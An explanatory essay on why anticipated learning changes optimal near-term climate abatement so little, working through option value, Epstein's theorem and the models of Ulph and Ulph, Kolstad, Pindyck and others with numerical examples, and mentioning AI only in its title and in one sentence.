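# Why anticipated learning about climate barely changes optimal near-term abatement, and whether the same holds for AI

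## The question of whether to act now or wait to learn

Governments set climate policy before they know how much damage warming will do. Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning its harm depends on the amount that has built up in the atmosphere, not on one year's emissions. Abatement, which means cutting emissions below the level they would reach without policy, costs money now, and its benefits arrive over decades. Research continues in the meantime, so a government can expect to know more when it next chooses its emissions. Economists call this anticipated learning and ask whether it should change what the government does today. The theory began in the 1970s with work on whether to develop wild land, and climate economists took it up in the 1990s. The same question arises for any technology whose harms become clear only with use, including AI.

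There are intuitive arguments both for waiting and for acting now. A government might delay abatement because the money could turn out to be wasted, or it might cut emissions more sharply because carbon dioxide can't be recovered once emitted. Webster (2000) observed in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* that "wait to learn" was the more common argument in policy debates, while the economic literature had reached no consensus.

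### A decision in two periods

Webster reduces the problem to two decisions. The government chooses emissions x₁ now and x₂ in, say, ten years. The severity of climate damage, θ, is unknown today, but the government can assign probabilities to its possible values. The cost in each period, C₁(x₁, θ) and C₂(x₁, x₂, θ), is the expense of abatement plus the damage from warming. Today's emissions appear in the second cost because the gas is still in the air.

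Suppose first that no news arrives. The government then has to pick a single x₂ that does well on average, and it chooses x₁ to minimise

E[C₁(x₁, θ)] + min over x₂ of E[C₂(x₁, x₂, θ)],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by today's probabilities. If research will reveal θ before the second decision, the government can fit x₂ to whatever it finds, and it chooses x₁ to minimise

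E[C₁(x₁, θ)] + E[min over x₂ of C₂(x₁, x₂, θ)].

The two calculations differ only in the order of "min" and "E". The best first choice is x₁ᴺ without learning and x₁ᴸ with it, and the learning effect is x₁ᴸ − x₁ᴺ. If this is negative, anticipated learning lowers optimal emissions today, which means more abatement. In both calculations, the government has the same beliefs about θ today and does not know what the news will be.

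The effect of expecting to learn is easily confused with the effect of uncertainty itself, which is the difference between planning for a range of possible damages and planning for their known average. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives an example in which uncertainty alone has no effect but expecting to learn does. A firm orders machines now, hires workers later and sells its output at a price it cannot yet know. If no news about the price will arrive before it hires, a firm that maximises expected profit bases its order only on the average price. If news will arrive, the order changes, up or down depending on the technology.

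The learning effect measures a change in the first decision, not how policy will shift after we learn more. A government that discovers severe damages will tighten x₂, perhaps drastically, but x₂ is the second decision. Webster points out that several well-known climate studies answered related but different questions. Manne and Richels, for instance, compared the best choice under certainty with the best choice under uncertainty that is later resolved.

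The value of information is the amount by which expected costs fall because the government can respond to what it learns. It can be very large even when the learning effect is zero. Suppose the best emissions level in the second period is equally likely to be 2 or 10 units, and the cost of missing it is the square of the gap. Without learning, the government picks 6, misses by 4 in either case and incurs a cost of 16. With learning, it picks the best level and the cost is zero, so the research is worth 16. The research would be worth more if the two possible levels were further apart. But if today's emissions don't affect which level will be best later (the link between the two choices that Webster studied), the government should emit the same amount today whether or not it expects the research to succeed.

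### Land that nobody can restore

The case for caution goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the argument in a form that is easy to quantify.

A planner can develop the whole of a wild valley or none of it. Developing it now yields 2 in the first period, and preserving it yields 0. In the second period, developed land yields 10 for certain, while preserved land yields either 18 or 0, with even odds, depending on whether a plant that grows there proves useful. Research on the plant will settle that regardless of what the planner does. The planner can still develop a preserved valley at the start of the second period but can never restore a developed one.

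| | No learning before period 2 | Complete learning before period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Preserve now | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + ½ × 18 + ½ × 10 = 14 |

A planner who expects no news should develop now. Preserved land is worth only 9 on average in the second period, so the planner would develop it then anyway, and waiting forfeits the 2. A planner who expects news should preserve the valley, because they can then keep it wild if the plant proves useful and develop it if not. Anticipated learning therefore favours the choice that keeps more options open, which is called the irreversibility effect. The effect disappears if the land can be restored for free, since the planner can then take the 2 now and still respond to the news.

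Fisher and Hanemann call the difference between 14 and 10 the option value of preserving. If the first-period gain from developing is between 0 and 4, the prospect of learning changes the decision from developing to preserving. If the gain is 5, the planner develops with or without that prospect. If developing loses 1 in the first period, the planner preserves in either case, and the research is still worth 4. So even in this example, where development is completely irreversible, the prospect of learning changes today's choice only if the choice was already fairly close.

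The general proof uses Jensen's inequality. The average value of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least its value at the average input, and the reverse holds for a concave (downward-curving) function. Let p be the planner's probability that the plant is useful. Preserved land is then worth the larger of 10 and 18p in the second period, which is a convex function of p. At p = ½, the land is worth 10. Research will move p to either 0 or 1, making the land worth 10 or 18, for an average of 14.

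Henry considered a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. People seem to grasp this. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) report that their subjects' choices strongly support Henry's result.

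Fisher and Hanemann also try to calculate a realistic option value, using a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the Mexican state of Jalisco. They assume a one-in-four chance that preserving its habitat brings any benefit. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation, yet the option value is $0.328 billion. The current benefits of development must exceed those of preservation by that much before development is worthwhile. Several inputs are invented, so the figure illustrates the method more than it estimates the actual value.

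In the climate case, emitting takes the place of developing. Emissions cannot fall below zero in these models (the emissions floor), so a government that learns that damages are severe cannot remove what it has already emitted. Anticipated learning should therefore favour lower emissions today.

### Equipment whose cost nobody can recover

Abatement is also partly irreversible. Cutting emissions requires spending on power plants, insulation and machinery, and most of that money can't be recovered if the cuts prove unnecessary. Economists call this spending sunk abatement capital.

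Suppose a carbon-free power plant costs 10 if the government orders it today and 12 if it orders in ten years, and that the plant is useful only after that. It will be worth 24 if damages prove severe and nothing if they prove mild, with even odds. Without learning, ordering today gives an expected gain of 12 − 10 = 2, and ordering later gives 12 − 12 = 0, so the government orders today. With learning, it can wait and pay the 12 only after bad news, for an expected gain of ½ × (24 − 12) = 6, so it waits. The logic is the same as in the valley, but here the flexible choice is to abate less. Epstein proved a version in which the size of the order can vary. A producer can buy capital early at a low price and top up later at a higher one, and the more informative the news it expects in between, the smaller its first order.

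So one irreversibility is a reason to abate more today, and the other is a reason to abate less. The two effects may differ in size, so they don't necessarily cancel, though many readers have explained the small learning effects in climate models that way. Kolstad and later modellers took up the condition for an exact offset, which is much stricter than having opposite signs.

### What decides the direction

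The valley and the power plant are all-or-nothing choices. Emissions are a matter of degree, and for such choices Epstein supplied the general tool. Let ξ be the posterior, the list of probabilities that the decision maker will hold after the news. Define

J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ),

where the zᵢ are the possible states of the world, U is the payoff, and x₂ ranges only over the options that x₁ has left open. J is the best the decision maker can expect after choosing x₁ and arriving at beliefs ξ. Its slope, ∂J/∂x₁, is the marginal value of today's choice: what a little more x₁ would turn out to be worth under those beliefs.

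Epstein's theorem depends on how this slope varies with ξ. Better information raises the optimal x₁ or leaves it unchanged if ∂J/∂x₁ is convex in ξ, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged if ∂J/∂x₁ is concave. If ∂J/∂x₁ is neither, some improvements in information raise x₁ and others lower it. The reason is Jensen's inequality again. Seen from today, the possible posteriors average out to the prior however good the research is, and better research only spreads them further apart. When the marginal value is convex, that spread increases its average, so more x₁ becomes worthwhile.

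Epstein applies this to a planner who can pave farmland but never unpave it, with x₁ as the farmland left intact. An extra acre matters later only if the planner, after hearing the news, wants to keep every acre. Its marginal value is therefore the larger of zero and a straight line in ξ. This is convex, so the planner paves less now when better information is coming. Research can affect today's decision only if it helps separate cases in which the planner will keep every remaining acre from cases in which the planner will pave more.

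Irreversibility does not always determine how the prospect of learning changes today's choice, though. In Epstein's next example, a person divides wealth between spending and saving and will later learn about the return on savings. Spending is irreversible, which is a reason to save until the news arrives, but better information also makes the future more comfortable, which is a reason to spend now. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra money loses its worth as a person gets richer. The prospect of learning makes the person save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, it has no effect on saving.

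Like spending, today's emissions affect tomorrow's welfare directly, through the accumulated stock, as well as limiting tomorrow's options. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good that people consume in two periods and that may prove toxic in proportion to total consumption. They also find that the shape of the utility function can determine whether expected news raises or lowers consumption today. With constant relative risk aversion, and ignoring the floor on consumption, expected news lowers consumption today if risk aversion is below 1, raises it if risk aversion is above 1, and has no effect at 1. Better information makes society richer on average, so it worries less about the future. But it also makes the future more variable from today's perspective, because behaviour will change with the news, and this leads a prudent society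 to consume less now. When utility is logarithmic (risk aversion of 1), the two effects cancel, even though the information is valuable and changes second-period consumption.

The effects can be large. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues, with risk aversion at one half, optimal consumption today falls from 10 with no news coming to 4 with news coming that will move the odds from even to 70–30. It falls to less than 2 if consumption in the second period cannot go below zero.

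Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Gollier and colleagues imply. Much of this disagreement is about what the conditions have to guarantee. Gollier and colleagues want the effect of learning to have the same direction for every possible improvement in information, which is impossible when the marginal value is neither convex nor concave. In that case, a particular improvement could still have an effect in either direction. Climate tends to be a problem of this kind, as Ulph and Ulph showed for irreversible emissions.

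Theory alone therefore gives neither the sign nor the size of the learning effect for climate, so economists turned to integrated assessment models, computer models that join an economy to a simple climate and are used to find the best path of emissions. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus built. By Webster's account, studies by Nordhaus, by Kolstad and by Ulph and Ulph looked for a learning effect in such models and found almost none. They disagreed on its sign, with Nordhaus finding slightly more abatement today and Ulph and Ulph less. Webster reports two explanations from these studies, that the emissions floor never binds and that one period's emissions add little to a stock that decays so slowly. Gollier and colleagues suggest another, that many of these models assume logarithmic utility, but they leave testing this in a model like DICE to others. None of these explanations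 involves two irreversibilities cancelling out.

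## Ulph and Ulph on emissions that cannot be taken back

In the early 1990s, several economists applied the lesson of the wild valley to the climate, arguing that a government which expects to learn more should cut emissions more sharply in the meantime. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, trace the suggestion to two 1993 papers, one by Chichilnisky and Heal and one by Fisher and Hanemann. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, tested the argument on a very simple climate model and found that it doesn't hold in general. In the working-paper version, they add that government advisers on climate policy seemed to accept the argument.

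### A model with one irreversibility

The model has the same two-period form as Webster's. Emissions bring benefits in each period because cutting them costs money. Damage depends on the accumulated stock of emissions, and second-period emissions cannot be negative. The government's emissions affect how much harm a severe outcome does, but not how likely it is. Narain and Fisher call this kind of risk unavoidable.

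Ulph and Ulph, like Kolstad, use "irreversible" in a narrow sense, to mean that emissions can't fall below zero. The stock of pollutant may still shrink through natural decay, but the government can't speed this up. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, distinguish this limit on decisions from damage that nature cannot repair, which the literature tends to confuse with it. Some economists model such damage by assuming, for instance, that the air and oceans lose their capacity to absorb the pollutant once the stock passes a threshold. Narain and Fisher use a stricter definition, in which an irreversible stock neither decays nor responds to abatement. They cite an estimate that 13–18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years.

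The emissions floor narrows the range of stocks the government can reach, since high emissions today rule out a low stock tomorrow. The government can still choose any later level of emissions from zero upwards, whatever it emitted before.

### Why learning can raise emissions

A small example shows how the model works. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not Ulph and Ulph's. The total cost over the two periods is

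(a₁ − x₁)²/2 + (a₂ − x₂)²/2 + θ(x₁ + x₂)²/2.

Here x₁ and x₂ are emissions, and a₁ and a₂ are what emissions would be without policy, so a₁ − x₁ is today's abatement. The first two terms are the costs of abatement, and the third is the damage, which grows with the square of the stock and in proportion to the unknown severity θ. For simplicity, the stock does not decay.

Let m be the value of θ that the government expects when it chooses x₂. Because the cost is proportional to θ, only this average matters. The government abates until the cost of one more unit of abatement equals the damage that the unit would avoid:

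a₂ − x₂ = m(x₁ + x₂), which gives x₂ = (a₂ − m x₁)/(1 + m).

The damage done by one more unit of emissions today is m times the stock. Putting in the formula for x₂ turns this into

marginal damage of x₁ = (x₁ + a₂) × m/(1 + m).

The fraction m/(1 + m) is 0 when m is 0, ½ when m is 1 and ⅔ when m is 2. It rises more and more slowly because a government that expects worse damage also cuts more tomorrow, so today's emissions become part of a smaller stock. Anticipated learning spreads out the possible values of m. Because the curve is concave, this lowers the average marginal damage, by Jensen's inequality. A government that expects to learn therefore expects less harm from emitting today, and it emits more.

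Suppose a₁ = a₂ = 1 and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Without learning, the government uses the average θ of 1. It emits ⅓ in each period, and one more unit today would do ⅔ of a unit of damage. Now suppose it will learn θ before the second period but still emits ⅓ today. If θ turns out to be 0, it will emit freely and today's extra unit will do no harm. If θ turns out to be 2, it will cut x₂ to 1/9, which leaves a stock of 4/9, and the extra unit will do 8/9 of a unit of damage. The average damage is 4/9, less than the ⅔ without learning, so the government raises x₁ to ½, where marginal cost and marginal damage match again. Abatement today falls by a quarter, from ⅔ to ½.

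The effect is much smaller in milder cases:

| Possible values of θ (even odds) | Abatement today, no learning | Abatement today, learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.0194 | −1.0% |
| 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.163 | −1.9% |
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.154 | −7.7% |
| 0 or 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | −25% |

The floor does not affect any of these results. Even when θ is 2, the government's preferred x₂ is exactly zero, so it would not choose a lower value if it could.

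In three of the four cases, θ is either nothing or twice its average, so relative to its best guess the government is equally uncertain. The learning effect still ranges from 1% to 25% of abatement. What differs is how steeply the marginal damage rises as the stock grows, which is θ itself. If θ is m(1 − s) or m(1 + s) and m is small, learning lowers abatement by a share of roughly

s² × m / ((1 + m)(1 + 2m)).

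For small m this is close to s²m, so it shrinks along with m. When θ is small, the government changes x₂ only slightly whatever it learns, so the stock ends up almost the same after good news as after bad. The damage from an extra unit emitted today is then almost exactly proportional to θ, so its average is almost the same whether or not the government learns θ.

In the limiting case where each unit does the same harm regardless of the stock, total damage is θ(x₁ + x₂). An extra unit today does θ of damage no matter what the government does later, so the learning effect is zero, with or without a floor.

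The term s² also matters, because research rarely settles a question. In the earlier case, θ is 0 or 2 with even odds. If the news will only move those odds to three to one, in one direction or the other, the expected θ becomes 0.5 or 1.5, and abatement today falls by 4.5% instead of 25%.

### When the floor binds

Suppose that emissions without policy are higher in the first period than in the second, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and that θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If the government could remove carbon dioxide from the air as easily as it cuts emissions, then without learning it would emit 1.67 in the first period and −0.33 in the second. But emissions cannot fall below zero, so the best it can do is emit 1.50 in the first period and nothing in the second.

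Once x₂ reaches 0, the flattening disappears, because the government can't respond to worse news by shrinking the stock any further. The marginal damage of today's emissions is then m x₁, which rises linearly with m. If x₁ stays at 1.50 and the government learns θ, it will emit 1/6 after good news, bringing the stock to 1.67, and an extra unit emitted today will do 0.83 of damage. After bad news it will emit nothing, and the extra unit will do 2.25. The average is 1.54, compared with 1.50 without learning. Learning therefore raises the expected marginal damage of today's emissions, and the government lowers them to about 1.48.

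| First-period emissions | No learning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emissions possible | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Emissions cannot go below zero | 1.50 | 1.48 |

The floor changes the sign of the learning effect, but its effect on the level of emissions is far larger, lowering them from 1.67 to 1.50 even when nobody expects to learn anything. Narain and Fisher count this kind of shift as an irreversibility effect too, and the theoretical part of their paper has no learning in it. Comparing results across this literature therefore requires checking whether an author means the change in the learning effect or the change in the level of emissions.

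Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In the example, it is enough that the floor binds when no learning is expected. Learning then cannot raise today's emissions. Whatever the government learns, x₂ will be at least zero, so the stock will be at least x₁ and an extra unit emitted today will do at least θx₁ of damage. On average that is at least m x₁, where m is the average θ, and m x₁ is the marginal damage without learning when the floor binds. Learning therefore cannot reduce the expected marginal damage of today's emissions. The same argument works for any damage function that is θ times a convex function of the stock.

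### Why Epstein's theorem gives no answer

Epstein's theorem gives the direction in which learning shifts today's choice if the marginal value of that choice is either convex or concave in the government's later beliefs. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest climate model meets neither condition. In the example, the marginal damage of x₁ is the marginal value with its sign reversed. With x₁ fixed at 1.50, marginal damage rises with the expected severity m, at a slope that starts at 2.5 when m is zero and falls to 0.9 as m approaches ⅔. At m = ⅔ the government reaches the floor, and the slope jumps to 1.5 and stays there. Because the slope falls and then jumps up, marginal damage is neither concave nor convex, and the same is true of marginal value.

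As a result, the prospect of better research can either lower or raise the optimal level of emissions today, even for one government with one set of beliefs. In an example with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1 as before, and θ equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, a government that expects no news should emit 2.053 today. If it expects research that will move the probability of severe damage to either one third or two thirds, it should emit slightly less, 2.038. If it expects research that will reveal θ exactly, it should emit 2.069, more than with no research. The partial research affects today's emissions mainly through the kink, while the complete research also adds the chance of learning that the gas is harmless.

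Gollier and colleagues found a similar reversal in one of their simulations of a toxic good, with relative risk aversion of 2. Slightly better research lowers consumption today if the expected news would move even odds to about 57–43, but raises it if the news would move them to about 67–33. They solved each simulation with and without the floor. The two solutions are identical until the expected news is strong enough to move even odds to roughly 55–45, so a floor that the government never expects to reach has no effect. With logarithmic utility, any drop in consumption beyond that point comes from the floor alone, which supports the idea that the floor favours caution.

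Gollier and colleagues credit Freixas and Laffont (1984) with noticing earlier that the irreversibility effect can reverse when today's choice directly affects later welfare, as it does with a stock pollutant. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, later replaced Epstein's condition with a necessary and sufficient one that applies to the functions a modeller writes down. They also proved that the direction of the effect is generally ambiguous, and identified all the specifications for which it is not.

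The main dissent comes from Narain and colleagues, who dispute a conclusion they attribute to Epstein, that the irreversibility effect fails whenever today's choice directly affects tomorrow's benefits. They show that the effect can survive in such problems, and *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* also finds that Epstein's theorem applies to more of them than economists had thought. The correction is fair, but it doesn't settle the climate case. In the example above, the direction changes with the quality of the research, so no theorem could assign it a single sign.

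### What the simulation found

Theory did not settle whether the prospect of learning raises or lowers optimal abatement today, so Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and the emissions floor to an empirical model of global warming that Maddison had published in 1994. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information lowered optimal abatement today. Narain and Fisher report that the sufficient condition from the two-period model no longer held once Ulph and Ulph moved to many periods, and that emissions were higher with learning than without.

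When the floor does not bind, learning leads to higher emissions in the example. Webster's review lists a floor that never binds among the explanations for the small learning effects in models of this period, and Gollier and colleagues thought it generally unlikely that a government would want negative emissions. In their view, the real danger of emitting too much today is having to make very deep cuts later, which is costly but possible.

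That judgement depends on how far emissions have to fall anyway. The floor matters more for a government that already plans to bring its emissions close to zero, because it has little left to cut if the news is bad. Cheap technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air would make the floor matter less, because the government could then bring its emissions below zero.

Adaptation also makes the floor less important. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, extended the analysis to a society that can spend money on coping with a warmer climate as well as on cutting emissions. Such a society can also adapt after bad news, so it loses less from being unable to undo past emissions. They conclude that adaptation makes it more likely that the prospect of learning justifies less action now. They also reviewed the existing numerical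 studies and found rather small effects on current policy, but warned that this might reflect the models economists had chosen. The example gives some reason to take the warning seriously, because replacing a gently rising damage curve with a steep one increased the effect from 1% to 25%.

Times Higher Education presented the work as showing that cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging and that raising them might be beneficial. It quoted Alistair Ulph as saying that cuts would mean much higher fuel prices, that "No one really knows if global warming is real", and that preventing warming would be cheaper in future than people expected.

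The learning effect supports none of this, because the best policy can involve substantial cuts with or without learning. When θ is equally likely to be 0, meaning the gas does no harm, or 0.2, a government should still cut today's emissions by 15.4% if it expects to learn, compared with 16.7% if it doesn't. Fuel prices and falling costs may be separate reasons to delay, but they would apply just as well if nobody expected to learn anything. Lange and Treich (2008) make the general point in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* that neither uncertainty nor learning is an argument for higher or lower emissions until someone has worked through the particular costs and benefits over time.

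Ulph and Ulph's result is also poor evidence for the popular explanation that two irreversibilities cancel, because their model, as Narain and Fisher note, contains no abatement capital. In the example, too, second-period abatement costs (a₂ − x₂)²/2 whatever the government did in the first period, so the government can't be left with useless equipment. Sunk spending therefore can't be why learning lowers abatement in such a model, nor can it keep the effect small by offsetting the floor. When the floor is slack, neither irreversibility affects the result, but learning still lowers abatement because the government can adjust its later emissions to the news. Testing whether sunk equipment and the floor offset each other requires a model that contains both, such as Kolstad's.

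## Kolstad and later models with two irreversibilities

Charles Kolstad analyzed sunk abatement capital and irreversible emissions together in two 1996 papers. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) sets out the theory. The prospect of learning gives a government one reason to emit less today and another to invest less in pollution control, but it cannot do both because it needs the equipment to cut emissions.

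Kolstad also separated the irreversibility effect from risk aversion. A government that dislikes risk may cut emissions as insurance, accepting a known cost to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. It has this reason to abate even if it will never learn anything more about the climate, so the reason isn't part of the learning effect.

Kolstad had already studied the tension in a three-period model in 1992. Pindyck (1998) describes the model in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. The pollutant never decays, and the government can cut emissions in the first or second period. Between those periods, it learns more about the benefits of cutting emissions. If none of the cost of abatement is sunk, faster learning lowers optimal emissions in the first period, just as a planner who expects to learn more preserves the wild valley. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning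 can raise or lower optimal first-period emissions.

### Kolstad's growth model

In theory, each irreversibility shifts optimal near-term abatement in a known direction, but their combined effect is ambiguous, so Kolstad used a numerical model in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996). It is a stochastic growth model, which represents an economy growing over time under uncertainty. Warming reduces the economy's output, and the government chooses abatement to maximise the discounted welfare of present and future people. The government is initially uncertain how severe the damages are and learns about this gradually.

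Kolstad found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases and a small effect from sunk abatement capital. In Narain and Fisher's description of this result, the government invests less in abatement when the capital is irreversible, but it doesn't invest more when the stock of gases is irreversible.

In Kolstad's model, one irreversibility has no effect and the other has only a small one. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the two cancel, which would require each to have a noticeable effect on its own and the two effects to be about equal.

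Narain and Fisher argue that Kolstad's definitions partly explain the result. He counted only the emissions floor as an irreversibility on the emissions side. In their model, the floor binds only when the government inherits a large stock of gas and wants to get rid of it as fast as possible. It never binds after the economy reaches a steady state.

Kolstad treated capital as sunk if it wears out slowly. Narain and Fisher object that durable equipment can still be resold. A lorry lasts for years, but its owner can sell it tomorrow. Durability also affects investment for a reason unrelated to regret, because a government with long-lasting equipment has less to replace each year. Narain and Fisher prefer to call capital sunk if converting it back into consumption, or into other kinds of capital, is prohibitively expensive.

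Kolstad's definition is still reasonable for equipment that nobody can resell. Much abatement spending goes to such equipment, including wall insulation and filters fitted to a particular chimney. The rate of wear then determines how long a mistaken investment lasts, and a machine that wears out before new information arrives can't cause regret afterwards.

*The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher 2000), a later working paper, compares an economy that can convert abatement equipment back into consumption with one that can't. If both start with little equipment, their consumption is identical throughout, because neither would gain by converting any. Their consumption differs only if they start with more equipment than is optimal. Sunk capital therefore resembles the emissions floor, since a limit on converting equipment has no effect on a government that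 would never want to convert it. The model contains no learning, however, and what a government learns could leave it with too much equipment.

The numerical results in Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* also suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, because it may induce more flexibility. A power company that expects a tax to last forty years has reason to build plants that pay for themselves over forty years. If it expects the tax to last five, it is more likely to burn gas instead of coal in the plants it already has, or to run its dirtiest plants less often. These measures may cost more per ton in the long run, but the company can stop them at any time. Emissions fall while the research continues, and less money is wasted if the damages turn out to be mild.

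Policy therefore partly determines how much capital is sunk. A government worried about wasting money on abatement could choose forms that are cheaper to reverse instead of abating less. But a country with few durable low-carbon plants would have more to build after bad news about the climate.

### Uncertainty about the damage from each ton

Later modellers disagreed about which irreversibility is stronger. In Pindyck's model, the prospect of learning always favours delay. News arrives continuously, and the government chooses when to act. Each ton of the accumulated pollutant does θ dollars of damage a year. The government knows today's θ, but changes in technology, farming or population will move it up or down at random. The government can cut emissions to zero once and for all, at a sunk cost of k dollars per ton of yearly emissions.

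Let i be the discount rate, δ the share of the stock that decays each year and σ the yearly standard deviation of proportional changes in θ. If θ were constant, the government should act once the present value of the damage avoided exceeds the cost, which happens when θ reaches k × i × (i + δ). If θ fluctuates with no trend, it should wait until θ reaches

θ* = γ/(γ − 1) × k × i × (i + δ), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2i/σ²).

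The multiplier γ/(γ − 1) is always above 1. It rises with σ because the more θ may change, the more the government gains by waiting to see how it changes before committing the money.

In Pindyck's numerical example, a country emits 300,000 tons a year and can stop for $2 billion. The discount rate is 4%, the decay rate is 2% and σ is 20%. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, stopping is worthwhile if damage exceeds $16 per ton. Damage is currently $20 per ton, so spending the $2 billion now would avoid $2.5 billion of damage, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until damage reaches $32 per ton.

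The gap between $16 and $32 is a learning effect in the strict sense. Damage is proportional to θ and θ has no trend, so a government that could never observe changes in θ would plan using today's value and act at $16.

Pindyck's formula also shows the effect of a longer-lasting pollutant. The figures below keep his other assumptions, and the bottom row sets the decay rate to zero.

| Damage per ton at which the government should act | θ constant | σ = 20% | σ = 40% |
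|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the stock decays each year | $16.0 | $32.0 | $59.7 |
| The stock never decays | $10.7 | $21.3 | $39.8 |

If the pollutant is permanent, all the thresholds are a third lower, because each ton does harm for longer. Pindyck calls this the "sunk benefit" of early action. But fluctuations of 20% double the threshold in both rows, because the multiplier does not include the decay rate. Permanent emissions are a reason to act earlier whether or not the government expects to learn, while sunk cost is a reason to act later only if the government expects to learn.

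The two irreversibilities therefore can't cancel in this version of the model, however large the environmental one is. A ton emitted this year does the same harm whatever the government does later, so it doesn't make later abatement any less useful, whereas adopting the policy gives up the option to wait.

How long the government should wait depends heavily on σ. If the assessed damage per ton moves by only 5% a year, the formula gives a threshold of about $19, and a government facing damage of $20 should act immediately. Pindyck points out that plausible discount rates for climate policy range only from 2% to 5%, whereas σ could be almost anything. Policy debates have nonetheless focused on the discount rate.

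The all-or-nothing choice exaggerates the delay, so Pindyck also let the government cut emissions in steps, each still irreversible and more expensive than the last. He assumed that θ rises by 1% a year on average and ran 10,000 simulations for each of many values of σ. When θ follows its trend exactly, the government immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000. As σ increases, it makes a smaller initial cut, because waiting is still worthwhile for part of the abatement.

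### Uncertainty about the stock

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, kept the sunk cost and the choice of timing but made the amount of pollutant uncertain instead of the damage from each unit. The stock drifts towards a long-run level set by emissions and natural decay, and random shocks push it above or below that path. A risk-averse government can pay a fixed, unrecoverable sum to lower emissions permanently. When the shocks are small, the two irreversibilities work in opposite directions and there is no simple irreversibility effect, but if the shocks are large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately.

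The results differ because the models treat damage differently. In Pindyck's basic model, damage rises in proportion to the stock, so shocks that leave the average stock unchanged also leave average damage unchanged. Saphores and Carr assume that the government's losses rise more than proportionally with the stock. By Jensen's inequality, bigger shocks then increase the expected loss.

Their formulas show how strong this can be. Suppose losses grow with the square of the stock and the typical size of the shocks is proportional to the stock. The expected benefit of a given cut in emissions is then proportional to

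1/(i + 2δ − v),

where v is the variance of the yearly shocks as a share of the stock. With a 4% discount rate and 2% decay, the denominator is 0.08 − v. Without shocks, the expression equals 12.5. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 20% a year, v is 0.04 and the expected benefit doubles. At a standard deviation of about 28%, it becomes infinite, while the cost of the cut stays the same.

Raising v increases both the harm that the government expects from emissions and the amount of news it will receive. Even a government that could never observe the stock would have more reason to cut emissions when v is large, so the result does not show a large learning effect in favour of abatement.

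Saphores and Carr's use of "option value" is also wider than the one in the valley example. They find that flexibility to delay can be valuable even when the future is certain. If the stock is still growing, a government may prefer to postpone the expense until the damage is large enough to justify it. If the stock is above its long-run level and falling, the benefits of a cut only shrink with time, so the government should make the cut now or not at all.

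The case of small shocks seems more relevant to carbon dioxide, because its concentration in the air departs from its trend by far less than 20% in a year. Uncertainty about climate is mostly about how much warming the gas will cause and how much harm the warming will do, and Pindyck's model points towards delay for that kind of uncertainty.

### Catastrophes that become more likely as the stock grows

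The models above take the chance of severe damage as given, but in Narain and Fisher's 1998 working paper the government can affect it. A person receives a fixed income each period and divides it between consumption, which causes emissions, and equipment that reduces them. A catastrophe may occur in any period, revealing whether the accumulated gas does high or low damage, and the person can then adjust. Higher consumption means less abatement, so the ratio of consumption with an irreversibility to consumption without it shows whether that irreversibility raises or lowers abatement.

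When the chance of a catastrophe was fixed, making equipment harder to convert mostly raised consumption, but by less than 1%. Making the stock last longer lowered consumption, and this effect was the larger one when they combined the two. When the chance of a catastrophe rose with the stock, the effect of irreversible capital disappeared. Equipment could now help prevent the catastrophe as well as limit its damage, which offset the reason to invest less. Making the stock last longer then reduced consumption by at least 10% in every period they plotted.

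Narain and Fisher concluded, contrary to earlier findings, that the irreversibility of emissions has a stronger effect than the irreversibility of capital. Their parameter values weaken this conclusion. The "reversible" emissions stock loses half its amount each period and the "irreversible" one loses 30%, so neither is close to permanent. The "irreversible" capital is half as convertible as the reversible kind. The simulation compares a moderate change in decay with a moderate change in convertibility, but there is no basis for treating the two changes as equivalent, and a different pair might have changed the ranking.

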